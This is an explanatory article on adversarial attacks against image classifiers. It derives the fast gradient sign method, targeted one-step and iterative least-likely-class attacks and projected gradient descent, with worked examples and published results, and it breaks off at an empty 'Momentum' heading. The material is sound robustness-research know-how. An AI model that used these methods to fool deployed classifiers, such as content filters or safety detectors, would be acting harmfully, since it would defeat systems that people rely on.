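# Targeted gradient-sign attacks on classifiers and the loss-difference objective

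## Classifiers, loss functions and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) recounts the most familiar one, in which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with high confidence after a change too faint for a person to see.

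That picture came from a gradient-sign attack, which changes every value in the input by the same small amount. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how the model's error would respond to a change in each value, and the sign of each number determines whether the corresponding value goes up or down. In the basic, untargeted form, any wrong label counts as success, and nobody had picked "gibbon" beforehand. In the targeted form, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance and can make it more probable, make the correct label less probable, or do both in a single step.

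### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier computes one score, called a logit, for each class it can output. The logits, written z, may be positive or negative, and the class with the highest logit is the model's answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

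Take a photograph of a dog and a classifier that has only three classes.

| Class | Logit z | e to the power z | Probability | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 54.60 | 0.876 | 0.13 |
| wolf | 2 | 7.39 | 0.118 | 2.13 |
| aeroplane | −1 | 0.37 | 0.006 | 5.13 |

The last column holds the cross-entropy loss for each class, which is minus the natural logarithm of that class's probability. In terms of logits, the loss for a class c is

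J(x, c) = log(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) − z_c

where x is the input and the sum runs over all the classes. For "dog" that is log(62.36) − 4, or 0.13. The loss is close to 0 when the probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

Training normally uses only the loss for the correct label, but an attacker can compute the loss for any label. Here y is the true class and t is the target class, the label the attacker wants. If the target is "aeroplane", the true-class loss J(x, y) is 0.13 and the target loss J(x, t) is 5.13. "Dog" and "wolf" are rival classes, since either could still score higher than "aeroplane".

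### The gradient with respect to the input

Training and attacking can use the same loss function. Training looks for weights, the network's adjustable internal numbers, that make the loss small on the training examples. An attack, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, keeps the weights fixed and searches for a small change to the input that makes the loss large. Because the weights don't change during an attack, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) deliberately omit them from the notation J(x, y) in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*.

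These attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇J. It has one entry for every value in the image. An entry of 0.002 means that raising that value by 1, with all others unchanged, would raise the loss by about 0.002. A negative entry means that the same increase would lower the loss. A 299 × 299 colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so its gradient has 268,203 entries. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradient for the weights during training, computes all of them in a single run.

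The gradient's entries describe the loss only near the current image. A deep network's loss is nonlinear, so an entry that is positive at that image may be negative some distance away. The gradient's reliability therefore depends partly on how far the attacker moves from the image.

### The budget ε

Without some limit the problem is trivial, since the attacker could replace the dog with a photograph of an aeroplane. The usual limit in gradient-sign attacks is the perturbation budget ε (epsilon), the most that any single input value may change:

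|x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

Here x is the original image and x' the altered one. The L∞ norm, or max norm, of the perturbation is the largest change to any value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe it as a maximum budget for each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. Two other common measures are the L2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L0, which counts the altered pixels.

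When pixel values run from 0 to 255, an attack with ε = 16 can change a value of 100 to anything from 84 to 116. It can lower a value of 250 to 234 but can raise it only to 255. The attack can change every value in the image by up to the full budget at the same time. A budget of 16 is about 6% of the range. If pixels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the same budget is 16/255, or about 0.063.

Studies using photographs often set 16 as the upper limit for the budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tried budgets up to 128, then kept to 16 or less for their remaining experiments because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 contest organised by Google Brain, in which the budget for each batch of 100 images was drawn at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16.

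The appropriate budget depends on the data. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used ε = 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 64 steps out of 255. They argued that each pixel in these images means little more than "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the altered digits easily. For the panda image, they used a change equal to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. A success rate therefore means little without the budget and the kind of image. Even then, ε only approximates what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner point out that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

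### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed spending the whole budget in one move. Their fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is

x' = x + ε sign(∇J(x, y))

It adds ε to each value whose increase would raise the true-class loss and subtracts ε from each value whose increase would lower it.

The sign function keeps the sign of each gradient entry and discards its size. With ε = 16, entries of 0.002 and 0.2 both produce a change of +16, and an entry of −0.05 produces a change of −16. This is the most effective change the per-value budget allows, as long as the loss is linear over the step. Implementations then usually clip the result to the permitted pixel range.

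In the method's first tests, on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got a simple softmax classifier to mislabel 99.9% of the altered images, and a maxout network, a deeper model, to mislabel 89.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% of the altered images with ε = 0.1. All three figures include wrong labels of any kind. The method is not guaranteed to change the label of any individual image.

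### What the attacker can reach

FGSM needs a gradient, and not every attacker can compute one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system and black-box when the attacker has little or none. Grey-box attacks lie between them, for example when the attacker knows a network's architecture but not its weights. For gradient attacks, it is more useful to classify attackers by what they can do with the model, much as Kurakin and colleagues do in their account of the competition.

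An attacker who knows the model, including its weights, can run backpropagation and apply the formula directly. Defenders study this case because it shows how well a system resists a worst-case adversary.

An attacker who can only query the model can still estimate the gradient if the model returns probabilities or logits, by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. If the model returns only the final label, the attacker has to search for the boundary where the label changes. NIST reports that recent query-based techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also use the model's replies to train a copy, called a substitute model, and compute gradients on that.

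An attacker who has no access to a model has to build the altered image on a different model and hope that it also works on the hidden one. If it does, the attack has transferred. Attackers in the 2017 competition were in this position because they submitted their programs without having seen the classifiers used to test the results.

### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

If an attack on the dog photograph shifts the three logits to 2 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and −1 for "aeroplane", the true-class loss rises from 0.13 to 1.33 and the classifier predicts "wolf". An untargeted attack would then have succeeded, but an attacker targeting "aeroplane" would have made almost no progress, since the probability of that class has risen only from 0.6% to 1.3%.

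The misclassification rate is the share of attacked inputs that receive any wrong label, and the target success rate is the share that receive the label the attacker chose. If an attack makes a classifier mislabel all of a hundred dog photographs, but never with the chosen label, its misclassification rate is 100% and its target success rate is 0%. Because the target is itself a wrong label, the target success rate on a given set of images can never exceed the misclassification rate.

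Gaps of this kind occur in practice. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used a slower optimisation method to make 100 targeted images against VGG-16, a standard image classifier, which gave all of them their target labels. They then submitted the same images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model they could not inspect. The service gave 57% of the images labels unrelated to their true content, but only 2% received a label close to the target. The researchers had to judge both figures by eye because the service used its own set of labels, but the gap is too wide to depend on a few doubtful cases.

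The competition scored untargeted and targeted attacks in separate tracks. An untargeted attack earned a point whenever a defending classifier gave a wrong label, while a targeted attack earned one only when the classifier gave the assigned label. The same team won both tracks, with about 78% of the available points in the untargeted track and 40% in the targeted one. Kurakin and colleagues report that every targeted entry scored zero against at least one defence.

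Even when the attack stays the same, these rates can change with the classifier's ordinary error and the choice of target label. A model that classifies only 80% of clean images correctly has a misclassification rate of 20% without any attack, so Liu and colleagues used only images that all five of their models classified correctly. The target matters because making a classifier label a dog as a wolf is presumably easier than making it label the dog as an aeroplane. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for a random wrong label, the easiest one and the hardest one. Liu and colleagues hand-picked target labels far in meaning from the true one, which makes the test harder.

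### From a slow optimiser to a fast step, 2013–2014

Attacks on classifiers predate deep learning. NIST traces adversarial examples to 2004, when they were used against linear models in spam filters, and credits two groups with independently finding in 2013 that an attacker could produce such inputs by gradient optimisation. One of these groups, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, extended the problem to deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Their formulation was already targeted. Given an image x and a chosen label l, they looked for the smallest change r, measured by the L2 norm, such that the classifier labels x + r as l and every pixel stays within its legal range. One figure shows varied photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, classified as an ostrich after changes that are hard to see.

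Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a given outcome, whereas a gradient-sign attack tries to produce the outcome with a change of fixed size.

Their version is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated it. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the chosen label, using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that improves its answer over many gradient evaluations. To find the weight between the two terms, they had to rerun the optimisation for each value they tried. Kurakin and colleagues call the method "quite slow" and note that, because it looks for the smallest change that works, rounding the pixels to 8 bits can sometimes undo the change.

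The slowness of L-BFGS mattered most to people who wanted to train networks on adversarial examples, since training needs new ones as the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the amount of computation L-BFGS requires as one reason earlier work had not explored such training extensively. FGSM reduced this to one gradient computation per image. The 2014 formula also dropped the chosen label, pushing the image away from its true class without specifying which wrong class it should land in.

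## One gradient-sign step toward a chosen class

An attacker can target a chosen label t with the speed of FGSM by computing the gradient of the target loss J(x, t) and taking one step that lowers the loss.

### Deriving the step

Let r be the change to the image, with one entry rᵢ for each input value, and let gᵢ be the matching entry of the gradient ∇J(x, t). Close to the original image, the target loss is approximately linear:

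J(x + r, t) ≈ J(x, t) + Σᵢ gᵢrᵢ

The first term on the right does not depend on r, so the attacker has to make the sum as negative as possible while keeping every rᵢ between −ε and ε. Each input value has its own limit and its own term in the sum, so the attacker can settle them one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is −ε, and where it is negative the best choice is +ε. Either way the term comes to −ε|gᵢ|. The whole step is therefore

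x' = x − ε sign(∇J(x, t))

and the predicted fall in the target loss is ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|, the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

Chan (2020) derives the same step from Hölder's inequality in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*. The inequality implies that Σᵢ gᵢrᵢ is at least minus the largest |rᵢ| times the sum of the |gᵢ|. The sign step attains this lower bound, so no other change within the budget can lower the linear approximation further.

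Suppose an input has three values, the gradient of the target loss is (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and ε = 0.1. The step is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), and the predicted fall in the loss is 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.08. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry reaches the budget, would be (−0.04, +0.1, −0.02). Its predicted fall is 0.06, because it changes two of the values by less than the budget allows. The proportional direction is best when the budget instead limits the straight-line (L2) length of the change, as Chan also shows.

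Photographs have far more than three values, so small gradient entries add up. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in linear models, the effect on the output grows with the number of values, even though the limit on the change to each value stays the same. A 299 × 299 colour image has 268,203 values. If the average absolute gradient entry is only 0.00001 on the 0 to 255 scale, a step with ε = 2 has a predicted loss reduction of about 5.4, enough to raise the chosen class's probability from 0.1% to about 21%.

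For logistic regression, a two-class model that computes a single weighted sum of its inputs, the sign step is exactly the most damaging change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a step of ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM and the targeted step can differ when there are three or more classes, but they are identical with two because making one class less probable makes the other more probable.

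### Two changes from FGSM

The targeted formula replaces the true class y in FGSM with the target class t, and the plus sign with a minus sign. Making only one of these changes gives a different attack.

| Formula | Effect near the original image |
|---|---|
| x + ε sign(∇J(x, y)) | FGSM: the true class becomes less probable |
| x − ε sign(∇J(x, t)) | Targeted step: the target class becomes more probable |
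| x + ε sign(∇J(x, t)) | Label swapped only: the target class becomes less probable |
| x − ε sign(∇J(x, y)) | Sign reversed only: the true class becomes more probable |

If the attacker swaps the label but doesn't reverse the sign, the step moves the image away from the class the attacker wants. Reversing the sign while keeping the true label makes the model surer of the right answer, at least at first. But when Liu and colleagues moved a photograph of an anemone fish along the gradient of VGG-16 in the direction that should have raised the true class's probability, the image left the true class's region much sooner than it did along a random direction. They attribute this to the gradient changing dramatically with distance. A programmer who has the sign wrong and checks only the misclassification rate at a large ε could therefore miss the mistake.

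Papers are inconsistent about the name and sign of this step. Carlini and Wagner call the formula with the target label and the minus sign "fast gradient sign", although the 2014 original had neither. The correct sign depends on what J measures. Chan keeps the plus sign but defines J as the target's lead over the highest-scoring other class, which an attacker wants to increase.

### The least-likely class and a random class

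Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, call the formula the one-step target class method and give two ways to pick the target. In "step l.l." the target is the least-likely class, meaning the class the model gives the lowest probability on the clean image. For the dog photograph with three classes, that is "aeroplane", at 0.6%. In "step rnd." the target is a random class.

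Neither version needs the true label. Finding the least-likely class takes almost no extra computation, because the network must compute its output before backpropagation anyway.

Choosing the least-likely class also avoids most easy targets on a dataset with many similar classes. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, so a random target may be similar to the true class. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured the distance between the least-likely and true classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They treated two labels as unrelated if the shortest path between them was longer than 5, and found that 96.6% of their least-likely targets were unrelated to the true class.

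### What "step l.l." does to accuracy

Kurakin and colleagues ran "step l.l." against Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set. They also tried a version made deeper by two extra blocks of layers. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 accuracy also counts images whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring.

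| Model, standard training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, top-1 | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Inception v3, top-5 | 94.0% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| Deeper version, top-1 | 78.7% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 31.6% |

A change of at most 2 levels out of 255 lowered Inception v3's top-1 accuracy by 47.6 percentage points. Random noise does far less damage. When Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15 levels to photographs that five other networks had all classified correctly, each network still got at least 87% of them right.

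Aiming at the least-likely class also produced about as many errors as aiming at no particular class. Kurakin and colleagues reported top-1 error rates on ImageNet of roughly 63% to 69% for untargeted FGSM with budgets between 2 and 32. Inception v3's error rates under "step l.l.", which targets the least-likely class, ran from 69% to 73%.

### Why a larger step barely helped

Raising the budget from 2 to 16 lowered Inception v3's accuracy by only another 1.3 points. Between 8 and 16, accuracy rose by 2.3 points. With 50,000 images, chance would rarely produce a difference much larger than half a point, so the attack was weaker at 16 than at 8.

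FGSM gains little from a larger budget either. Kurakin and colleagues tested it on a standard model partway through training, and accuracy fell from 76.8% to 40.7% at ε = 2 and to 36.7% at ε = 16.

A one-step attack computes its gradient once, at the original image. The budget ε sets only how far the image moves in the resulting direction, so, apart from clipping, every ε puts the image on the same straight line. Under the linear approximation, the loss falls eight times as much at ε = 16 as at ε = 2. In the example with 268,203 values, the predicted fall at ε = 16 is about 43. But a class with a probability of one in a million has a loss of only 13.8, and the loss cannot go below 0, so the prediction must fail well before the step is complete.

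A little curvature is enough to reverse the gain. For the earlier three-value input, the predicted fall in the target loss is 0.8ε. If the loss bends upwards along the line, the real fall might instead be 0.8ε − 2ε². At ε = 0.1 the loss would then fall by 0.06 instead of the predicted 0.08. The largest fall, 0.08, would come at ε = 0.2, and by ε = 0.4 the loss would return to its starting value.

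Real networks are nonlinear in more complicated ways. Liu and colleagues moved one photograph along VGG-16's untargeted gradient and recorded the label that ResNet-152 gave it at each distance. The label became wrong after a small change, then returned to the correct one, and switched several more times before staying wrong. Here a larger change undid an error that a smaller one had caused, though the test used only one image and the gradient came from a different network.

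The best distance also differs from image to image. Carlini and Wagner searched for ε separately for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and the one-step method made Inception v3 give every photograph some wrong label. The successful changes averaged 0.004 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about one level out of 255. Kurakin and colleagues applied the same ε to every image in a test, which will be too large for some images and too small for others.

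### How often the step reaches its target

The accuracy figures for "step l.l." all measure misclassification, so they don't give the target success rate. A step can lower the target loss considerably without making the classifier output the target class. Suppose a step toward "aeroplane" changes the dog photograph's logits from 4 to 2 for "dog", from 2 to 3 for "wolf" and from −1 to 1 for "aeroplane". The target loss falls, as the derivation predicts, from 5.13 to 2.41, but the classifier outputs "wolf".

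Carlini and Wagner measured target success directly. They counted an attack as successful if any ε produced the target label, however visible the change, so their figures favor the one-step method.

| Images | Number of classes | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 1,000 | 100% (any wrong label) | 2% | 0% (least-likely class) |

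One step reaches a random target about half the time with ten classes but almost never with a thousand. In the thousand-class test, it never reached the least-likely class. Kurakin and colleagues attacked the same architecture, so in nearly all the errors they caused with "step l.l.", the classifier probably predicted a class other than the target.

Other ImageNet networks give much the same result. Su and colleagues ran the targeted step with random targets against 18 of them, from AlexNet to NASNet, using up to 1,000 photographs for each and leaving out any that the network misclassified before the attack. The target success rate was below 3% in every setting and fell as ε increased. Liu and colleagues used the proportional version of the step, which omits the sign function, and reached the target for 1 image in 100 on each of their five networks. They report that most of their images missed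 the target whatever the size of the change.

Overshooting would explain why a larger budget makes the attack less successful. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) describes a targeted one-step attack as working only with the right amount of change, because too little leaves the image short of the target class's region and too much carries it past. Overshooting matters less in an untargeted attack, because the region beyond the first wrong class is usually another wrong class.

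The line may also miss the target's region. Liu and colleagues mapped the labels on a flat slice through the space of possible images, containing the anemone fish photograph, VGG-16's gradient direction and one random direction. Depending on the network, the slice held between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 labels. A straight line within the slice can meet no more labels than that, so it is unlikely to meet a target picked in advance. This evidence is limited because it comes from one photograph and the untargeted gradient. A line that follows the gradient of the target loss should be more likely to reach the target's region, though the measured success rates suggest that the advantage is small.

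Having so many classes also makes the attack harder, because a single change to the image has to raise the target's logit above all 999 others. Goodfellow and colleagues note that even in softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, one perturbation usually cannot line up with the weights of all the classes at once. A direction that raises the target's logit relative to that of "dog" at the original image may not raise it relative to that of "wolf" once the image has moved.

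A gradient recomputed after a short step would account for any change in which class scores highest. When Carlini and Wagner replaced the single step with repeated small ones on the same Inception v3 network, the success rate rose from 2% to 99% for random targets and from 0% to 98% for the least-likely class.

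## The iterative least-likely-class attack

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin et al.) introduced the iterative least-likely class method. The attack follows the same loss as the one-step targeted attack but uses the perturbation budget gradually, taking short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

### The algorithm

1. Run the classifier on the clean image x and take the class with the lowest probability as the target t.
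2. Start from the clean image: x'₀ = x.
3. Compute the gradient of the target loss at the current image and move every value by a small amount α against the gradient's sign.
4. Clip every value to the budget and to the permitted pixel range.
5. Repeat lines 3 and 4 for a fixed number of steps.

Lines 3 and 4 together are

x'ₙ₊₁ = Clip(x'ₙ − α sign(∇J(x'ₙ, t)))

The attacker chooses the target once, on the clean image. Choosing again at every step would keep the attack from pushing the image toward a single class, because another class would become the least likely as soon as the first target gained probability.

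For a value vᵢ that a step has produced, the clipping rule is

Clip(vᵢ) = min(255, xᵢ + ε, max(0, xᵢ − ε, vᵢ))

The inner part raises a value that has fallen too low, and the outer part lowers one that has risen too high. If the original value is 5 and ε is 16, the limits are 0 and 21, so −1 becomes 0 and 22 becomes 21. Both limits come from the original image, so the total change stays within ε however many steps the attack takes.

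Carlini and Wagner print a version of the formula that clips only the individual step. Taken literally, it wouldn't enforce the budget, since each step is already smaller than ε, so the clipping is worth checking when copying the formula from a later paper.

Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1, so each step changes a pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale. If the original pixel values and ε are whole numbers, every intermediate image is a valid 8-bit image, so rounding can't undo the attack the way it sometimes did with L-BFGS.

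They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε.

| ε | ε + 4 | 1.25ε | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 32 | 36 | 40 | 36 |

The rule is a heuristic. Kurakin and colleagues wanted enough steps for the image to reach the edge of the budget, but few enough to keep the computation manageable. A value that always moves in the same direction needs ε steps to reach its limit. Each step in the opposite direction adds two to that total, because another step is needed to undo it. At ε = 16 a value can therefore take two steps in the opposite direction and still reach its limit, while at ε = 4 it can't take any. The attack needs 20 gradient computations per image at ε = 16, compared with one for the one-step attack.

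### Small steps on a curved loss

An example with two input values shows what the extra gradients buy. Let a and b be the changes to the two values, and suppose the target loss is

6 − a + 2(b − 1.5)²

Raising a always lowers the loss, but raising b lowers it only up to 1.5, after which the loss climbs again. With no change the loss is 10.5, and the gradient there shows that a small increase in either value would reduce it. With ε = 4, the one-step attack raises both values by 4, which increases the loss to 14.5, so the image ends further from the target class than it began.

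The iterative attack with α = 1 takes five steps:

| Step | a | b | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

After the second step, b has passed 1.5, so the sign of its gradient entry flips and the next step brings it back. On the fifth step, clipping holds a at 4. Choosing a better ε for the one-step attack wouldn't close the gap, because that attack has to change both values by the same amount. The lowest loss it can reach is about 4.4, at a = b = 1.75.

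In this example b ends well inside its limit. Kurakin and colleagues saw the same thing in real images: at ε = 32 their iterative attacks produced finer changes than the one-step attack and didn't always finish at the edge of the budget. For an iterative attack, then, ε is a ceiling on the change and need not be its actual size. (The finer changes are also easier for a camera to destroy.)

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, ran untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with budgets from 1 to 40 and steps of one level. As the budget grew, the iterative attack soon reached a misclassification rate of 100%, while one-step FGSM became less successful at large budgets. They too attribute this decline mainly to the assumption of linearity.

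The step size still needs care. In the example, b ends up jumping between 1 and 2 because a step of 1 can't land on 1.5. A smaller α would settle closer but would need more steps to bring a to 4. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping et al., 2019) reports that iterative sign attacks with a single start are highly sensitive to the step size, and draws the step size at random instead of fixing it.

### Why the least-likely class

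The ten classes of handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 are quite distinct, so any wrong label is a notable mistake. Kurakin and colleagues point out that on ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which they call an uninteresting error. Wiyatno and colleagues give the example of Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. An attack that reaches the least-likely class might instead make the classifier label a dog as an aeroplane.

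Untargeted attacks tend to change the label to a class that the network already ranked highly. *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (2022) gives figures for Places-365, a collection of scene photographs in 365 categories. In 41% of the cases where untargeted FGSM changed ResNet-50's label for a photograph, the new label was the class the network had originally ranked second. For DeepFool, an untargeted attack that moves toward the nearest estimated class boundary, the share was 66%. At least 58% of the new labels from FGSM were among the classes originally ranked second to fifth, out of 364 possible new labels.

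The algorithm works with any target. An attacker can change line 1 to pick a random wrong class, or the wrong class with the highest predicted probability, and leave the other lines unchanged.

### Easy and hard targets

The choice of target affects how much an image has to change. Carlini and Wagner ran the iterative attack with steps of 1/256 of the pixel range and searched for the smallest perturbation budget that produced the target label. The attack succeeded on at least 98% of images in every setting. The table gives the average budget it needed, converted to levels out of 255.

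| Images | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 | 48 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 1 (any wrong label) | 3 | 8 |

The hardest target needs about twice the perturbation of the easiest on digits, three times on CIFAR-10 and seven or eight times on ImageNet. A larger set of classes probably contains both closer and more distant targets. Although Carlini and Wagner label the ImageNet figure for the hardest target "least likely", they describe their hardest case as an approximation from 100 randomly sampled classes.

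On an undefended network, these differences hardly affect whether the attack works. Su and colleagues also tried least-likely targets on their ImageNet networks and found them harder than random ones, but the iterative attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) tested three CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, using one-step attacks with a perturbation budget of 8. They call the most probable wrong class the "most confusing" class.

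| One-step attack | Accuracy left, across the three networks |
|---|---|
| Untargeted FGSM | 47–63% |
| Most confusing class | 44–64% |
| Least-likely class | 71–80% |

Targeting the most confusing class did about as much damage as an untargeted attack, while targeting the least-likely class did far less. Wang and Zhang suggest that a slight change can rarely turn an image into something visually very different.

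More steps don't remove the difference. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16 and 100 steps, Wang and Zhang's largest network kept 7.4% accuracy under an untargeted attack and 26.6% under an attack with random targets. An earlier robust network of the same depth did about as well under the untargeted attack (7.3%) but much better under random targets (41.7%). Wang and Zhang suggest this may be because the earlier network was trained on random targets and with much more computation.

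The three kinds of target suit different purposes. A least-likely target tests whether an attacker can force an extreme error. Success is strong evidence of weakness, but failure is little evidence of safety, because a nearer class might have worked. Random targets estimate how well an attacker with an arbitrary goal would do on average. Targeting the most probable wrong class is the natural way to test whether a small change can cause any error.

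The most probable wrong class isn't always the easiest to reach. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing robustness, saves time by limiting its targeted attacks to the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows two ImageNet photographs on which all of AutoAttack's attempts failed, but attacks targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd succeeded.

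### The comparison on 50,000 photographs

Kurakin and colleagues compared three attacks on Inception v3, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and budgets from 2 to 128. The first was ordinary FGSM, which they call the fast method. The second was the "basic iterative" method, which repeats FGSM in small steps to push the image away from its true class, without a target class. The third was the iterative least-likely-class attack.

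FGSM halved top-1 accuracy even at the smallest values of ε, but accuracy fell little further until ε = 32. It then dropped almost to zero at ε = 128. Kurakin and colleagues don't attribute this last decline to the attack, because changing every pixel value by 128 levels damages the image so much that people can't recognise it either.

The basic iterative method did better than FGSM at budgets below 48 but stopped improving as the budget grew. The least-likely-class attack made the classifier mislabel most images at small budgets, while leaving them recognisable.

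*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* gives exact figures for budgets up to 16, again for Inception v3 with standard training. On clean images, the model's top-1 accuracy was 78.3% and its top-5 accuracy was 94.1%.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative, top-1 | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely, top-1 | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
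| Basic iterative, top-5 | 43.1% | 34.8% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
| Iterative least-likely, top-5 | 49.3% | 18.8% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

Each increase in the budget ε makes the iterative least-likely-class attack more effective, which is not true of its one-step version. The basic iterative method does more damage on only one measure, top-5 accuracy at ε = 2. With so few steps, the targeted attack can often move the true class out of first place without pushing it far down the ranking.

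The least-likely-class attack also caused more errors than the untargeted basic iterative attack on four networks that Kurakin and colleagues trained, three versions of Inception v3 and one Inception v4. At ε = 16 the error rates were 99% to 100% for the least-likely-class attack and 73% to 79% for the basic iterative one. This comparison shows that the least-likely-class attack is strong, but not that untargeted iteration is weak. Dong and colleagues ran the untargeted iterative attack on Inception v3 with the same budget and only ten steps, and the network misclassified all 1,000 photographs. It had classified all of them correctly before the attack, so the clean error rate can't explain the result. The untargeted attack presumably failed on about a quarter of the images in the earlier tests because of something about those particular networks or that code.

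### How often the attack reaches its target

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues write that the network misclassifies more than 99% of the examples produced by the iterative least-likely-class attack. This holds at ε = 16, where the error rate was 99.3%, but not at the smaller budgets, where it was 98.2% at ε = 8, 94.5% at ε = 4 and 76.7% at ε = 2. These rates include the 21.7% of photographs that the network misclassified without any attack.

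More importantly, these figures are all misclassification rates. Neither paper reports a target success rate, even though the attack was designed to produce the least-likely label.

Other experiments suggest that the target success rate is high when the budget is large enough. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed about 8 levels on average to reach the hardest ImageNet targets, so a budget of 16 is probably enough for most images. At ε = 4, many of the misclassified images were probably not classified as the target.

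Dong and colleagues measured target success at a fixed but very large budget. They averaged the logits of six networks, allowed changes of up to 48 levels and took 20 steps. The combined model classified 99.6% to 99.9% of the images as their target labels, depending on which six networks it contained. With the same budget, a single step succeeded on at most 0.5% of the images.

### Projected gradient descent

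Most later work calls attacks of this kind projected gradient descent (PGD). *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) describes a targeted form, which takes sign steps to lower the cross-entropy loss for the target. After each step, the attack projects the result onto the permitted region, meaning it moves to the nearest permitted point. When the budget limits each value separately, this projection is the same as the clipping rule above.

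PGD differs from the 2016 algorithm in two respects. The attacker is free to choose the step size and the number of steps, and usually begins at a random point within the budget instead of at the clean image:

x'₀ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn at random between −ε and ε

Targeted PGD can use any wrong class as its target. It is the same as the attack of Kurakin and colleagues when the target is the least-likely class, there is no random start, α = 1, and the step rule above is used.

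A random start lets the attacker run the attack several times and keep the best result. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran untargeted PGD on digits and CIFAR-10 images, using 100,000 random starts for each of several images. The loss levelled off after a few steps. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that a few restarts should find nearly as strong an attack as a great many would. However, the experiment tracked the true-class loss on datasets with ten classes, so it doesn't settle how targeted runs behave on ImageNet.

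A random start weakens a single-step attack. In Wang and Zhang's tests on CIFAR-10, the networks' accuracy against all three one-step attacks was about 4 to 12 percentage points higher when the attacks used a random start. This is at least partly because a step of ε often can't reach the limit from a random starting point. Suppose the attack needs to raise a value. If the random start has already raised it, clipping stops it at +ε, but if the start has lowered it, the step leaves it somewhere between 0 and +ε. On average the value ends only three quarters of the way to its limit. An attack with many steps can make up the difference, and Wang and Zhang found that the random start then had very little effect.

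### Momentum

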